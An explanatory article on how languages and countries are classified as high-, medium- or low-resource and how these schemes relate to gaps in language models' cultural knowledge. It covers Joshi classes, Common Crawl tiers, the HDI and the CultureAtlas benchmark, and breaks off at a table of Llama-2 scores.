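# High-, medium- and low-resource communities: how they are classified and why language models know some cultures less well

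## What cultural competence means for a language model, and what counts as a resource

Tests show that large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, know some cultures much better than others. Researchers often classify languages and communities as high-, medium- or low-resource according to how much usable data exists for each. English is high-resource in every scheme. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource, and the schemes disagree about many of the cases in between. Researchers who use these categories usually hypothesize that models know a culture poorly when developers had little text from it to train them on. Testing this hypothesis requires a few terms from machine learning and a working idea of what it means for a model to know a culture.

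### How a model learns from text

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Peru is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Lima". The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

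The probabilities come from training. Developers assemble a collection of text, called a corpus, and have the model predict each next token in it. When a prediction is inaccurate, the training procedure slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model answers, using a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Roughly, a model learns its facts about Peruvian weddings in pretraining, and fine-tuning has more influence on whether it mentions them.

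Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Agreeing on the answers is harder for culture than for arithmetic, because someone has to decide what counts as correct for millions of people.

### Facts, norms, and using them unprompted

The term "cultural competence" comes from healthcare, where it described a practitioner's ability to care for patients with diverse values and beliefs (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026, *CCBENCH*). For a language model, it means knowing a community's facts, norms and values and being able to apply them in context. Researchers weight these parts differently. According to Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) in *Culture is Not Trivia*, most work in the field pursues both knowledge of cultural facts and their appropriate use. Varadarajan and colleagues give nearly all the weight to use.

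Facts are the easiest part of cultural competence to picture. Someone cooking for a festival needs to know which dishes belong to it. Someone asking what people play at a harvest festival in India needs to know that the answer varies by region. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people across the country this question. The answer from the South was jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and the answer from Central India was kite flying.

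Norms are expectations about behaviour, and values are the convictions behind them. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who asks whether to tip the driver in Japan. The visitor wants to know what would seem rude. Norms are harder to grade than facts because members of a community differ over them. Varadarajan and colleagues account for these differences in their test. One of their Afghan norms is that a patient may hesitate to ask a doctor questions, and they tie it to two values, respect for authority and politeness. Each simulated patient accepts or rejects each value. A patient who accepts both follows the norm, one who rejects both avoids it, and one who accepts only one is neutral. If a model gave all of them the same "Afghan" advice, it would not suit some of them.

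The third part is applying this knowledge when the question does not name the culture. People rarely say which country they are in before asking for the emergency number. Dev and colleagues break the task into steps. The model first has to detect whether the answer depends on culture, as it does for a question about a typical breakfast but not for one about the boiling point of water. Then it has to infer which culture is relevant from clues such as the language, the word "flat" for an apartment, or the mention of a Tamil dish. It needs both steps to answer well, and if the clues are insufficient, Dev and colleagues want it to acknowledge the ambiguity.

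A language model can have learned a fact about a culture and still not use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question was about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct there. A benchmark that names the country in every question would miss this failure.

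### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

No one has a dataset that divides cultures cleanly, so researchers use a proxy they can count. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 378 papers on culture and language technology and found that 72.8% used language as the main proxy, 22.2% a country or region, and 5% something else. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of 90 papers, found the two nearly equal, with 37 papers using region, 35 language and 17 both. The surveys chose and counted papers differently, and the larger one includes a lot of work on translation, where language is the natural unit, but in both surveys almost all the papers used language or region.

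Researchers use country and language as proxies for culture for practical reasons. Countries have borders and published survey results, so a small team can cover fifty of them. Software can sort a corpus by language because language is visible in the text, whereas a web page seldom states its author's nationality. Country and language also overlap heavily. Adilazuarda and colleagues defend the shortcut as useful for showing how little models represent non-Western practices, and I agree that it is. It is less useful for explaining the gap, because a researcher who measures the amount of text by language and the model's knowledge by country may be comparing two different groups of people.

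French is an official language in 29 countries, including Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026). The question "When does the tax year end?" is the same French sentence in all of them, but the answer depends on the country. French's status as a high-resource language is very weak evidence of how much text is about Haiti.

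Arabic has more than 400 million speakers in 22 countries. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, collected preferred and discouraged behaviours for each country. In their data, alcohol is strictly prohibited in Saudi Arabia and Libya, limited to certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and subject to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Holding hands in public is listed as discouraged in Egypt and Syria but acceptable in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities. The raw material was in English, much of it from travel blogs and embassy advice, so it may overrepresent what visitors notice. But annotators, nearly all of them living in the countries concerned, checked the test items and rejected about 15% of the English candidates.

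A benchmark that treats Arabic speakers as one group ends up marking some of them wrong about their own lives. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) gives examples from existing tests. In one test, the correct way to eat kabsa, a dish of rice and meat, is with the hand, and the correct clothes for a man at a family gathering are a jellabiya and ghutra, a robe and headscarf. Both answers are right for some Gulf countries but wrong elsewhere. Another test marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés "in the Arabic culture". Keleg acknowledges choosing the first two examples for effect, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

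India has the opposite difficulty, because it is one country with 28 states and 22 official languages. Madhusudan and colleagues recruited five people in each of five regions and asked all of them 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and those answers matched on 52 of the 132 (39.4%). The regions agreed most often on traffic and transport and least often on festivals and rituals.

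The 39.4% figure is imprecise. Five people are a small sample for a region of India, and the matching rule was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive clothes. A looser rule would raise the figure. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out every question on which respondents within some region disagreed, and those are presumably the contested ones. It still seems safe to conclude that there is often no single "Indian" answer, since jallikattu and kite flying are different activities.

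Pairing each country with one language does not fix this. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this pairing for a dataset covering 29 countries, but acknowledges that it fails for highly multilingual societies such as India and Nigeria.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) states two assumptions behind using language as a stand-in for culture. The first is that a language represents its dominant culture, which for French means France rather than Senegal. The second is that a culture produces its written record mostly in one language. The paper also offers a counterexample in Egyptians who give their opinions online in English. Their writing counts toward the total for English, though it may contain a lot about Egyptian life.

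A better unit is the community, defined by both language and country, such as Spanish speakers in Peru. This separates Egyptians from Lebanese, and Tamil speakers in India from Hindi speakers. It still groups a banker in Lima with a farmer in the highlands, and it ignores change over time. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and found that 28% acknowledged their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture variation within the group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating all such labels as showing only part of a culture.

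### What counts as a resource

"Data" covers several different things, and a language can have plenty of one and hardly any of another.

Unlabelled text is ordinary writing that nobody has annotated, such as news, forum posts, novels and Wikipedia articles. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of it, and that much text exists only where people have already written a great deal for their own reasons.

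Labelled data are examples with a judgement or answer added by a person, such as a post marked as hate speech or a question with its correct reply. Fine-tuning and benchmarks depend on them. The amounts are far smaller than for unlabelled text, but each item takes human work. Liang and colleagues built 31,060 pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours for training, and needed 40 annotators to check the separate test material.

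Tools are software that handles a language, such as a program that recognises a page's language, a tokeniser that cuts text into tokens, a spelling checker or a translation system. They also affect the other two kinds of resource. For example, without a program that reliably recognises Quechua, developers cannot pick out the Quechua pages that exist.

All of this depends on people and money. Keleg calls Arabic privileged because it has a community of specialists and funding from some Arab governments, and these have led to several Arabic-centred models. Arabic-speaking countries do not benefit equally. The Arabic half of Liang and colleagues' training set has 1,219 pairs for Egypt and 417 for Mauritania.

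Labelled data about culture are unevenly spread across languages too. Chakraborty and colleagues looked at 235 papers that used language as a stand-in for culture and covered no more than ten groups each. Over half included English, and around a third included Chinese. All but nine of the 113 languages appeared in fewer than 20 papers. Researchers call this kind of distribution, with a few common items and many rare ones, a long tail.

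Coverage also varies by topic within a single country's data. Stepanyan and colleagues gathered cultural items from Wikidata, an open database of facts, then from a language model's output, and finally from local people in nine countries. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of what they collected. Food and clothing, which vary by region and change quickly, were scarce. Asking local people added about 200 items per topic that the other methods had not found. A country can therefore look well documented by total count even when very little is recorded about its food.

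### From a page of text to an answer

Scarce resources can affect an answer only by way of a chain of events, and information can drop out at each link.

A resource for a language model starts with people writing things down. Much everyday knowledge is never written down, which is why Stepanyan and colleagues went to local contributors. Some of what is written is in a language other than the community's own.

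Next, a crawler has to reach the page. A crawler is a program that moves through the web and saves what it finds. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. The archive does not include pages that are behind a login or on sites the crawler did not visit.

Developers then remove duplicates and harmful material from the archive, mix in other text, and decide how much of each language to include. If a filter mistakes a page in a small language for junk, the model isn't trained on that page.

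The model learns from the text that remains. A fact that occurs in thousands of documents changes the model's weights many times, while one that occurs in three may change them too little for the model to recall it. Fine-tuning is also part of this step, and it can counteract what the model learned from the corpus. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that they leaned more towards American answers afterwards.

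In the last stage, a user asks a question in some language, with or without naming a place. The orange pumpkin error occurred at this stage, and more Japanese text might not have fixed it. A user can't tell from a wrong answer which stage caused it, but researchers can narrow it down by varying the question. If the model answers correctly once they name the country, it had learned the fact but failed to use it. If it fails in every wording and language they try, the fact was probably lost earlier, and they have to search the corpus to find out whether it was ever there.

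## How languages are sorted by the amount of data available

Researchers can rarely search the text used to train commercial models, because most developers keep it private. Instead, they usually estimate how much of a language a model was trained on by counting public sources, such as Wikipedia pages, datasets or pages on the open web. A language's label can depend on which of these they count. Swahili, for example, is low-resource by one count and medium-resource by another.

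### The six Joshi classes

Many papers take their categories from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. Other researchers call these the Joshi classes.

Dutch and Somali have broadly similar numbers of native speakers, about 29 million and 18 million. But Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 5,500. Two large catalogues of language data had 69 entries for Dutch and two for Somali. The classification uses the number of Wikipedia articles and the number of catalogue entries as its axes.

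The first axis is unlabelled text, which Joshi and colleagues measure by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language. Wikipedia is free and easy to download, and Google had trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, on it. The second axis is labelled data, which they measure by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). They count each dataset as one, whatever its size, because sizes are hard to compare across tasks. A translation system needs millions of examples and a question-answering system about 100,000, while speech data are measured in hours. The drawback is that a tiny dataset raises a language's count as much as a huge one.

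Plotting the languages on these two axes gave six groups. The paper describes them in words and does not state numerical cut-offs.

- Class 0 has 2,191 languages, including Warlpiri in Australia. They have virtually no unlabelled text and no datasets in the catalogues.
- Class 1 has 222 languages, including Cherokee, Greenlandic and Bhojpuri. They have some unlabelled text but almost no labelled data.
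- Class 2 has 19 languages, including Zulu, Irish and Lao. Researchers have built a small number of labelled datasets for them.
- Class 3 has 28 languages, including Indonesian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. They have a strong web presence, but labelled data lag behind.
- Class 4 has 18 languages, including Russian, Korean and Vietnamese. They have about as much unlabelled text as the top class and fewer labelled datasets.
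- Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. They have plenty of both, after heavy investment by companies and governments.

The seven languages in class 5 have about 2.5 billion speakers between them. Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, which together have about 1 billion speakers.

Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, rebuilt the classes with data from late 2021 and found that a language's class depends a good deal on the choice of catalogue. When they added datasets from Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class. Of these, 84 moved up because the original catalogues had missed existing data. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4.

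Such omissions occur because LDC and ELRA charge membership fees and many researchers keep their data on their own pages. Ranathunga and de Silva reviewed the first 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language resources. Of the 56 papers that presented new datasets, only five had their data in a public repository.

The often-repeated share of languages with no data also depends partly on who compiled the list of languages. Joshi and colleagues list one Sri Lankan language twice, as "Sinhala" in class 0 and as "Sinhalese" in class 1. Ranathunga and de Silva used a fuller list of 6,420 languages and put 6,134 of them (96%) in class 0.

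Languages in the same class can also differ widely in how many speakers they have and how well software supports them. Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers, and Gorontalo, a language of Indonesia with 1 million, are both in class 1. When Ranathunga and de Silva checked, Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models all covered Gujarati, and none covered Gorontalo.

### From six classes to three labels

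To report results for high-, medium- and low-resource languages, researchers have to merge the six classes into three groups, and the 2020 paper gives no rule for doing so. It contrasts classes 0 to 2, which it describes as having limited or no data, with classes 3 to 5, but this provides only one of the two boundaries needed for three groups.

A researcher could label classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 medium and classes 4 and 5 high, which would make 25 languages high-resource. If only class 5 counted as high, there would be seven, and Russian and Korean would become medium. Moving class 2 up to medium would relabel only 19 languages, but they include Swahili, Zulu and Irish.

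Although they are a small share of the 2,485, these 19 languages can matter because most benchmarks of cultural knowledge cover a few dozen languages or fewer. Moving two or three languages between groups can therefore noticeably change a group's average.

Researchers sometimes apply the labels to a whole language and sometimes to one kind of data in that language. Hindi is in class 4, yet *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu and colleagues, 2024), a review of how papers use the term, includes a 2022 dataset of Hindi arithmetic problems among the papers that treat a language as low-resource because it lacks data. This is defensible, since Hindi can have plenty of news text and very few worked arithmetic problems. But it means that two results for "low-resource languages" may have no language in common. Researchers who cite the Joshi classes should also state which classes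 they merged.

### Counting web pages

Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, use a simpler scheme with a single axis. Their benchmark consists of riddles that native speakers wrote for 62 communities in 51 languages. They sort the languages by how many pages each has in one Common Crawl archive from August 2026:

- high: 10 million pages or more
- medium: 100,000 to 10 million
- low: 10,000 to 100,000
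- extremely low: fewer than 10,000, or none detected

A dialect takes the count of its parent language.

Common Crawl reported that its June 2026 archive contained 2.10 billion pages. In an archive of that size, a language needs about one page in 210 to be high-resource and one in 21,000 to be medium-resource. A language near the top of the medium tier can have a hundred times as many pages as one near the bottom.

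This scheme has two advantages over the Joshi classes. First, the cut-offs are explicit, so anyone with the counts can repeat the sorting. Second, most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, so its page counts reflect pretraining data more closely than Wikipedia's do.

Sorting languages by their number of pages in Common Crawl also has weaknesses. The cut-offs are fixed numbers, so a language could rise a tier because Common Crawl saved more pages that month. A long essay and a list of prices each count as one page. The count also includes many pages that developers may discard when they filter the archive.

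The counts also depend on software. Common Crawl identifies a page's language with CLD2, a language-detection program. In 2021 Ranathunga and de Silva found 160 languages in Common Crawl's statistics, compared with 318 that had a Wikipedia. A count of zero can therefore mean that nobody writes web pages in the language, or that CLD2 has no label for it.

### Four languages under both schemes

The table places four languages in each scheme. The third column assumes that classes 0 to 2 are low.

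| Language | Joshi class | Label from the class | Common Crawl tier | Where the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4 | High or medium | Medium or high; the benchmark does not include Hindi | Depends on whether "high" starts at class 4 or 5, and at 10 million pages |
| Swahili | 2 | Low | Medium | Rises when all web pages count |
| Sudanese Arabic | None given in the paper | None | High | Takes its tier from Arabic as a whole |
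| Warlpiri | 0 | Low | Extremely low | No real change |

Swahili is the clearest case of a changed label. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 2, with a small number of labelled datasets. Nguyen and colleagues put it in the medium tier, which means it has at least 100,000 pages in the archive. The two placements are compatible because they were made six years apart, and one scheme considers annotated data while the other considers only web text. "Medium" is the more relevant label for studying what a model could have learned in pretraining, but "low" may still be right for building a Swahili hate-speech filter.

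Sudanese Arabic has a high label for a different reason. Its tier reflects every page that the software recognises as Arabic, from Moroccan news sites to Saudi government notices. The label doesn't show how many of those pages are in Sudanese Arabic or about Sudan. Nguyen and colleagues report this problem, since Sudanese Arabic was among the eight communities whose riddles were hardest for models. The text of the 2020 paper treats Arabic as one language and gives no class for the Sudanese variety. A researcher who wanted one would have to use Arabic's class or count Sudanese material separately, and the two methods would probably give very different answers.

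Warlpiri, which has only a few thousand speakers, falls in the bottom tier under the rule about undetected languages. Ethnologue, a directory of the world's languages, rates it as stable, meaning that children still learn it at home. In 2021 Common Crawl's statistics included none of the 1,168 languages that Ethnologue rated as stable with few speakers. Warlpiri would leave the bottom tier only if the software can now recognise it and has found 10,000 pages in it.

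### What researchers mean by "low-resource"

Both schemes assume that "resource" means data. Nigatu and colleagues checked whether researchers use the word that way. They searched the main computational linguistics venues and two speech-processing conferences and found 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract. They labelled 541 of these by hand to separate papers about real low-resource languages from those that used the term for tasks with little labelled data in any language, or for experiments that made data scarce on purpose, for example by training on a small part of an English dataset. They then read a random sample of 150 papers from the first group, published between 2017 and 2023, to see how each defined the term.

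The definitions drew on four aspects:

- social and political conditions, such as a lack of money or the exclusion of a language from schools and government
- people and access, meaning native speakers, linguists, researchers and digital devices
- what people have produced in or for the language, including grammars, datasets and software
- the say that speakers have in which technology gets built

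Data was the most common criterion, but papers meant different things by it. In the breakdown of data criteria, a lack of labelled data was the most frequent at 39.8%. A lack of data available online accounted for 6.9% and a lack of digitised text for 1.7%. These shares are only a rough guide to the field, because Nigatu and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and make no quantitative claims. When researchers attribute gaps in cultural knowledge to a shortage of data, they usually mean a shortage of ordinary text for pretraining. A language can have a lot of that text and still be "low-resource" in the most common sense, which is a lack of labelled data.

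Some papers in the sample use a numerical threshold, such as around 10,000 or fewer verses of available text. Another paper's criterion is whether a language has enough data to train a deep learning model, a threshold that changes whenever methods improve or models grow. Swahili and Telugu were the most studied "low-resource" languages, with 14 papers each.

The review also compares pairs of languages in the same Joshi class, such as Cherokee and Greenlandic, which are both in class 1. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers, and Ethnologue rates it as endangered. Greenlandic has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland, where schools teach in it. Yet Cherokee has better digital support, including some speech processing. The shared class does not show that the two languages have different needs. More software would help Greenlandic, but Cherokee mainly needs children to learn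 it, and collecting more text would not solve that problem.

### Speakers, region and wealth

The comparison of Dutch and Somali suggests that the amount of data in a language does not simply follow its number of speakers, and that the schemes are therefore not just an indirect measure of population. Ranathunga and de Silva tested this across languages and found a correlation of 0.52 between a language's number of speakers and its number of Wikipedia articles, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

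They found a slightly stronger correlation, 0.56, with the wealth of the speakers. They estimated this wealth by dividing each country's gross domestic product (GDP) among its languages in proportion to native speakers, then adding up each language's shares across countries. A correlation of 0.56 means that this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in article counts, compared with about 27% for the number of speakers. The difference is small, and the two measures overlap because a language's share of GDP grows with its number of speakers, so the figures do not show how much wealth matters by itself. Much of the variation comes from factors other than these two.

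Region may partly explain why some languages have more data than others. Most of the resources that Ranathunga and de Silva examined favour Europe and the Indo-European languages, which they link to Europe's emphasis on developing language resources. This bias is stronger in LDC and ELRA than in Wikipedia or Hugging Face, so the Joshi classes' measure of labelled data also favours European languages. Two multilingual models, mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, show a similar bias. Of the languages they left out despite a large number of speakers and institutional support, 51% were African. Of the smaller or less established languages that at least one of them included, 75% were European and the rest were Asian.

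The gap was also growing when it was measured. In less than a year, Hugging Face gained 611 datasets for languages with many speakers and institutional support, and nine for all languages with few speakers combined. Because these counts change, any label based on them should include a date.

### One threshold or several measures

A single threshold appeals to researchers because they need groups to compare. If they sort 51 languages into three or four tiers, each tier may contain enough languages for a meaningful average. If they also split the languages by number of speakers, vitality and digital support, many groups would contain one language or none. Nigatu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for studies of many languages, but still want authors to document what they mean by "low-resource".

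Some evidence also supports measuring the amount of data first. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages, drawn from a database of grammatical features such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of corpora predicted a model's accuracy better than geography, language family or social factors did. Even the best model, GPT-4o, answered only 36.7% of the questions correctly, and no model beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer. Because the questions were about grammar, the result doesn't show that the amount of data also predicts what models know about customs such as weddings or tipping.

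Using several measures is most helpful when someone has to decide what to do for a language. Nigatu and colleagues suggest more exact terms, such as "low-web-resource" for a language with little text online and "expert-constrained" for one with few linguists or researchers. A single label can't capture all these shortages because they don't always occur together. Cherokee, for example, has good software but few speakers.

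A count of web pages is a better starting point than a Joshi class for the narrower question of whether scarce text explains what models don't know. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which has little to do with the number of datasets in a catalogue. But researchers should publish the count with its date and use tiers only to summarise. The 2026 tiers separate a language with 99,000 pages from one with 101,000, yet group the second with a language that has 9 million. With the raw counts, other researchers can redraw the boundaries or do without them.

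Even a better page count would not distinguish between countries that share a language. Nguyen and colleagues have to use the same total number of Spanish pages for Cuba, Peru, Argentina and Spain.

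## How countries and communities are sorted by resources and development

Researchers can separate places that share a language, such as Cuba and Spain, by sorting countries instead of languages. Some sort countries by economic development, assuming that richer societies produce more text. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Culture Left Behind* for CultureAtlas, a test made of true and false statements about customs in 193 countries.

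### Building a test from Wikipedia

For every country, Fung and colleagues started with Wikipedia articles on topics such as holidays, dining etiquette, education, and dating and marriage. They followed the links in those articles up to two steps, so an article on Chinese culture could lead to one on Chinese holidays and then to one on the New Year. They used the English articles and the versions in each country's main language, which they translated into English. This gave them about 41,000 pages and 907,000 sentences.

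Many of the sentences were about single events, such as how many Chinese universities appeared in a 2020 ranking. A classifier classed about 52% as general enough to keep, and further filtering left 127,000. Fung and colleagues rewrote sentences that made no sense alone, for example by replacing a pronoun with the name it stood for. They then used a language model to label each sentence with any country, region, ethnic group, religion, age group or occupation it mentioned or implied.

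A test also needs false statements, because a model that always answered "true" would otherwise get full marks. Fung and colleagues had a language model invent them on the same topics. One true statement is that people in Bhutan wear colourfully patterned silk kira, a traditional dress, for festivals. The matching false statement describes "Khyenkhor Robes", woven with threads that monks have blessed. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove obviously absurd inventions and a web search to remove any that turned out to have support. The final test has 10,000 statements.

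Five judges checked ten random samples from each step. They approved 93.2% of the finished true statements and 92.0% of the false ones. The judges identified with places such as the United States, China, Korea and India, so their approval is weak evidence about the statements on Laos or Bhutan. Some labels are doubtful even for countries the judges knew. For example, the test counts it as false that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney, though this is an everyday meal in Andhra Pradesh.

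Because the test's statements come from Wikipedia, they cover only customs that someone has described there. Developers also train their models on Wikipedia, so for a poorly documented country, the statements cover the part of its culture most likely to be in the training data. The gap between countries could well be wider for customs that nobody has written about.

### Three levels without thresholds

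Fung and colleagues compare models' scores at three resource levels and give examples of each:

- high: the United States, China, France, Spain and Japan
- medium: Türkiye, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia and Argentina
- low: Laos, Bhutan, Congo and Serbia

They sort by the economic development of the whole society, which they say affects how much text is available for training. They do not name a measure of development or say where one level ends and the next begins.

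*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to evaluate a method of making models more aware of culture. It describes the levels differently, using the availability of linguistic and digital resources and the level of socioeconomic development, but gives no thresholds for either. It also reads "Congo" as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the original could mean either country with that name.

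Shen and colleagues' version would change the level of some countries. A rich country with little text in its language should be high-resource by development alone, but they would allow it to be low-resource, because they include groups underrepresented either for economic reasons or because their language is small or poorly documented. They do not explain how to weigh the criteria when one gives "high" and the other "low".

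### What the Human Development Index measures

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the obvious measure to try, because the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it for nearly every country. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so it covers more than economic development. But schooling seems relevant here, since people who cannot read and write do not add text to the web.

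UNDP converts each part to a score between 0 and 1 and then combines the three:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)
- Education = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (mean years of schooling ÷ 15)
- Income = (ln income − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)
- HDI = the cube root of health × education × income

Expected years are the years of schooling a child starting school now can expect to complete, and mean years are the average number adults have completed. Income is gross national income per person in dollars, adjusted for prices. The "ln" is the natural logarithm, so an extra $1,000 adds more to a poor country's score than to a rich country's. Because UNDP multiplies the parts, a very low score on one pulls the total down more than it would in an ordinary average.

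For example, UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) lists Iceland with a life expectancy of 82.7 years, 18.9 expected and 13.9 mean years of schooling, and an income of $69,117. Its health score is 62.7 ÷ 65, or 0.965. Expected schooling is above the 18-year maximum, so it scores 1. Mean schooling scores 0.927, which makes the average for education 0.963. The income score is 0.988. The product of the health, education and income scores is 0.918, and its cube root is 0.972, Iceland's published HDI.

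UNDP also sorts countries into four tiers. A score of 0.800 or more is very high, 0.700 to 0.799 is high, 0.550 to 0.699 is medium, and anything below 0.550 is low. In the latest edition, 81 countries are in the top tier, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026). Unlike CultureAtlas, UNDP sets thresholds for its tiers, but its formula includes nothing about language or the web.

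### Comparing the levels with development and web text

The CultureAtlas levels do not match the HDI. China, which CultureAtlas classes as high-resource, scored 0.813 for 2025 and had only just entered the top HDI tier, according to Shen Sheng's *China enters very high human development group* (2026). Türkiye, classed as medium-resource, scored 0.853 for 2023 in UNDP's *Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index* (2025). The two scores are for different years, but the index changes slowly. It rose by just 0.001 worldwide in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Any HDI cut-off that made China high-resource would also make Türkiye high-resource.

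Serbia's place in the low group is even harder to explain. Serbia is in UNDP's top tier, as the Belgrade newspaper Politika reported in *УН* (2026), and so is China. World Report Now's *Serbia*, which displays World Bank data, lists it as an upper-middle-income country where 87.7% of people used the internet in 2024, compared with the site's world figure of 73.6%. Bhutan fits the low group better, although the *Human Development Report 2025* gives it a Human Development Index of 0.698 for 2023, just below UNDP's second-highest tier.

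The total size of a country's economy fits the examples better than its level of development does. Serbia's economy was $100 billion in 2025, according to World Report Now, much smaller than that of any country in the medium group. The high-resource countries have larger economies than the medium ones. This may be a coincidence, since Fung and colleagues do not say how they chose the examples. But size could plausibly matter, because a large population writes more than a small one with the same income per person.

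Serbia might still be low-resource if there were little text in Serbian. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check. It sorts languages into three levels using FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, and gives each country the level of its dominant language. The table compares these labels with those in CultureAtlas for 13 countries.

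| Countries | Level given by Fung and colleagues | Level given by Misra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China, France, Spain, Japan | High | High |
| Türkiye, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia | Medium | Medium |
| Argentina | Medium | High |
| Serbia | Low | Medium |
| Congo (either country) | Low | High |
| Bhutan | Low | Low |

The labels match for ten of the 13 countries, so the CultureAtlas levels are a fair guide to web text for the high and medium groups. They are much less reliable for the low group. Neither criterion supports placing Serbia in the low group.

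The label for Congo has the opposite problem. Both Congos are classed as high-resource because their official language is French, but most French text has nothing to do with either country. The CultureAtlas label would probably be a better predictor of how well a model knows Congolese customs.

Iceland ranks first in the 2026 HDI ranking, with a score of 0.975, and South Sudan ranks last (Zachrisen, *Global utvikling i krabbegir*, 2026). Sorting by development would make Iceland high-resource and South Sudan low-resource. Misra and colleagues classify them the opposite way because Icelandic is a small language and South Sudan's official language is English. A test of cultural knowledge needs a measure of how much text exists about each country, and both methods use a proxy for it. Icelanders are few but well educated and almost all online, so they have written a great deal about themselves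 for such a small population. Little of the web's English text comes from South Sudan.

For each country, Fung and colleagues publish the number of Wikipedia documents with customs specific to a region within it. This count comes closer to measuring how much text is about the country. Iran, in the medium group, has 22 of these documents, while Laos has 80 and Bhutan 53. South Sudan has 13 and Iceland none.

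These counts are too rough to replace the levels. Syria and Kuwait also have counts of zero, and since Wikipedia has long articles on Damascus and Aleppo, the software probably failed to match some places to their countries. A small country may also have few customs that belong to only one region. Still, Fung and colleagues' data do not show that a medium-resource country always has more text than a low-resource one.

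### Communities inside a country

CultureAtlas covers 1,089 states or provinces, 10,436 cities and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups (groups defined by ethnicity and language), but Fung and colleagues assign resource levels by country. All 56 of China's official ethnic groups, which CultureAtlas includes, therefore count as high-resource, as do the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona.

National development scores also hide differences within countries. UNDP publishes a version of the HDI that lowers a country's score when health, schooling and income are unequally spread. This adjustment lowers Türkiye's score by 17%, from 0.853 to 0.708. A single development level for Türkiye therefore covers people with very different chances of going to school, getting online and writing about their lives.

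The results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, suggest that these internal differences affect models' knowledge. It scored 35.0 out of 100 on statements that apply across a country and 22.1 on statements specific to one region. For ethnicity, the scores were 35.5 and 27.5. Fung and colleagues made this comparison on only one model, and a weak one, but the 13-point drop within countries is larger than many of the gaps they found between levels.

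The total of 2,557 groups also overstates how many living communities the test covers. It includes the Hittites and the Etruscans, whose languages died out about two thousand years ago or earlier. The published counts show 70 entries for Hittite and 58 for Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak.

### How models scored at each level

Fung and colleagues asked models to judge whether each statement was true. They report three measures:

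- Precision is the share of the statements a model accepted that really were true.
- Recall is the share of the true statements that the model accepted.
- The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

The chat version of Llama-2-7B had a precision of 86.8%, a recall of 45.6% and an F-score of 59.8 on high-resource countries. The statements it accepted were usually true, but it rejected more than half of all true statements.

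| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 59.8 | 56.6 | 33.5 |
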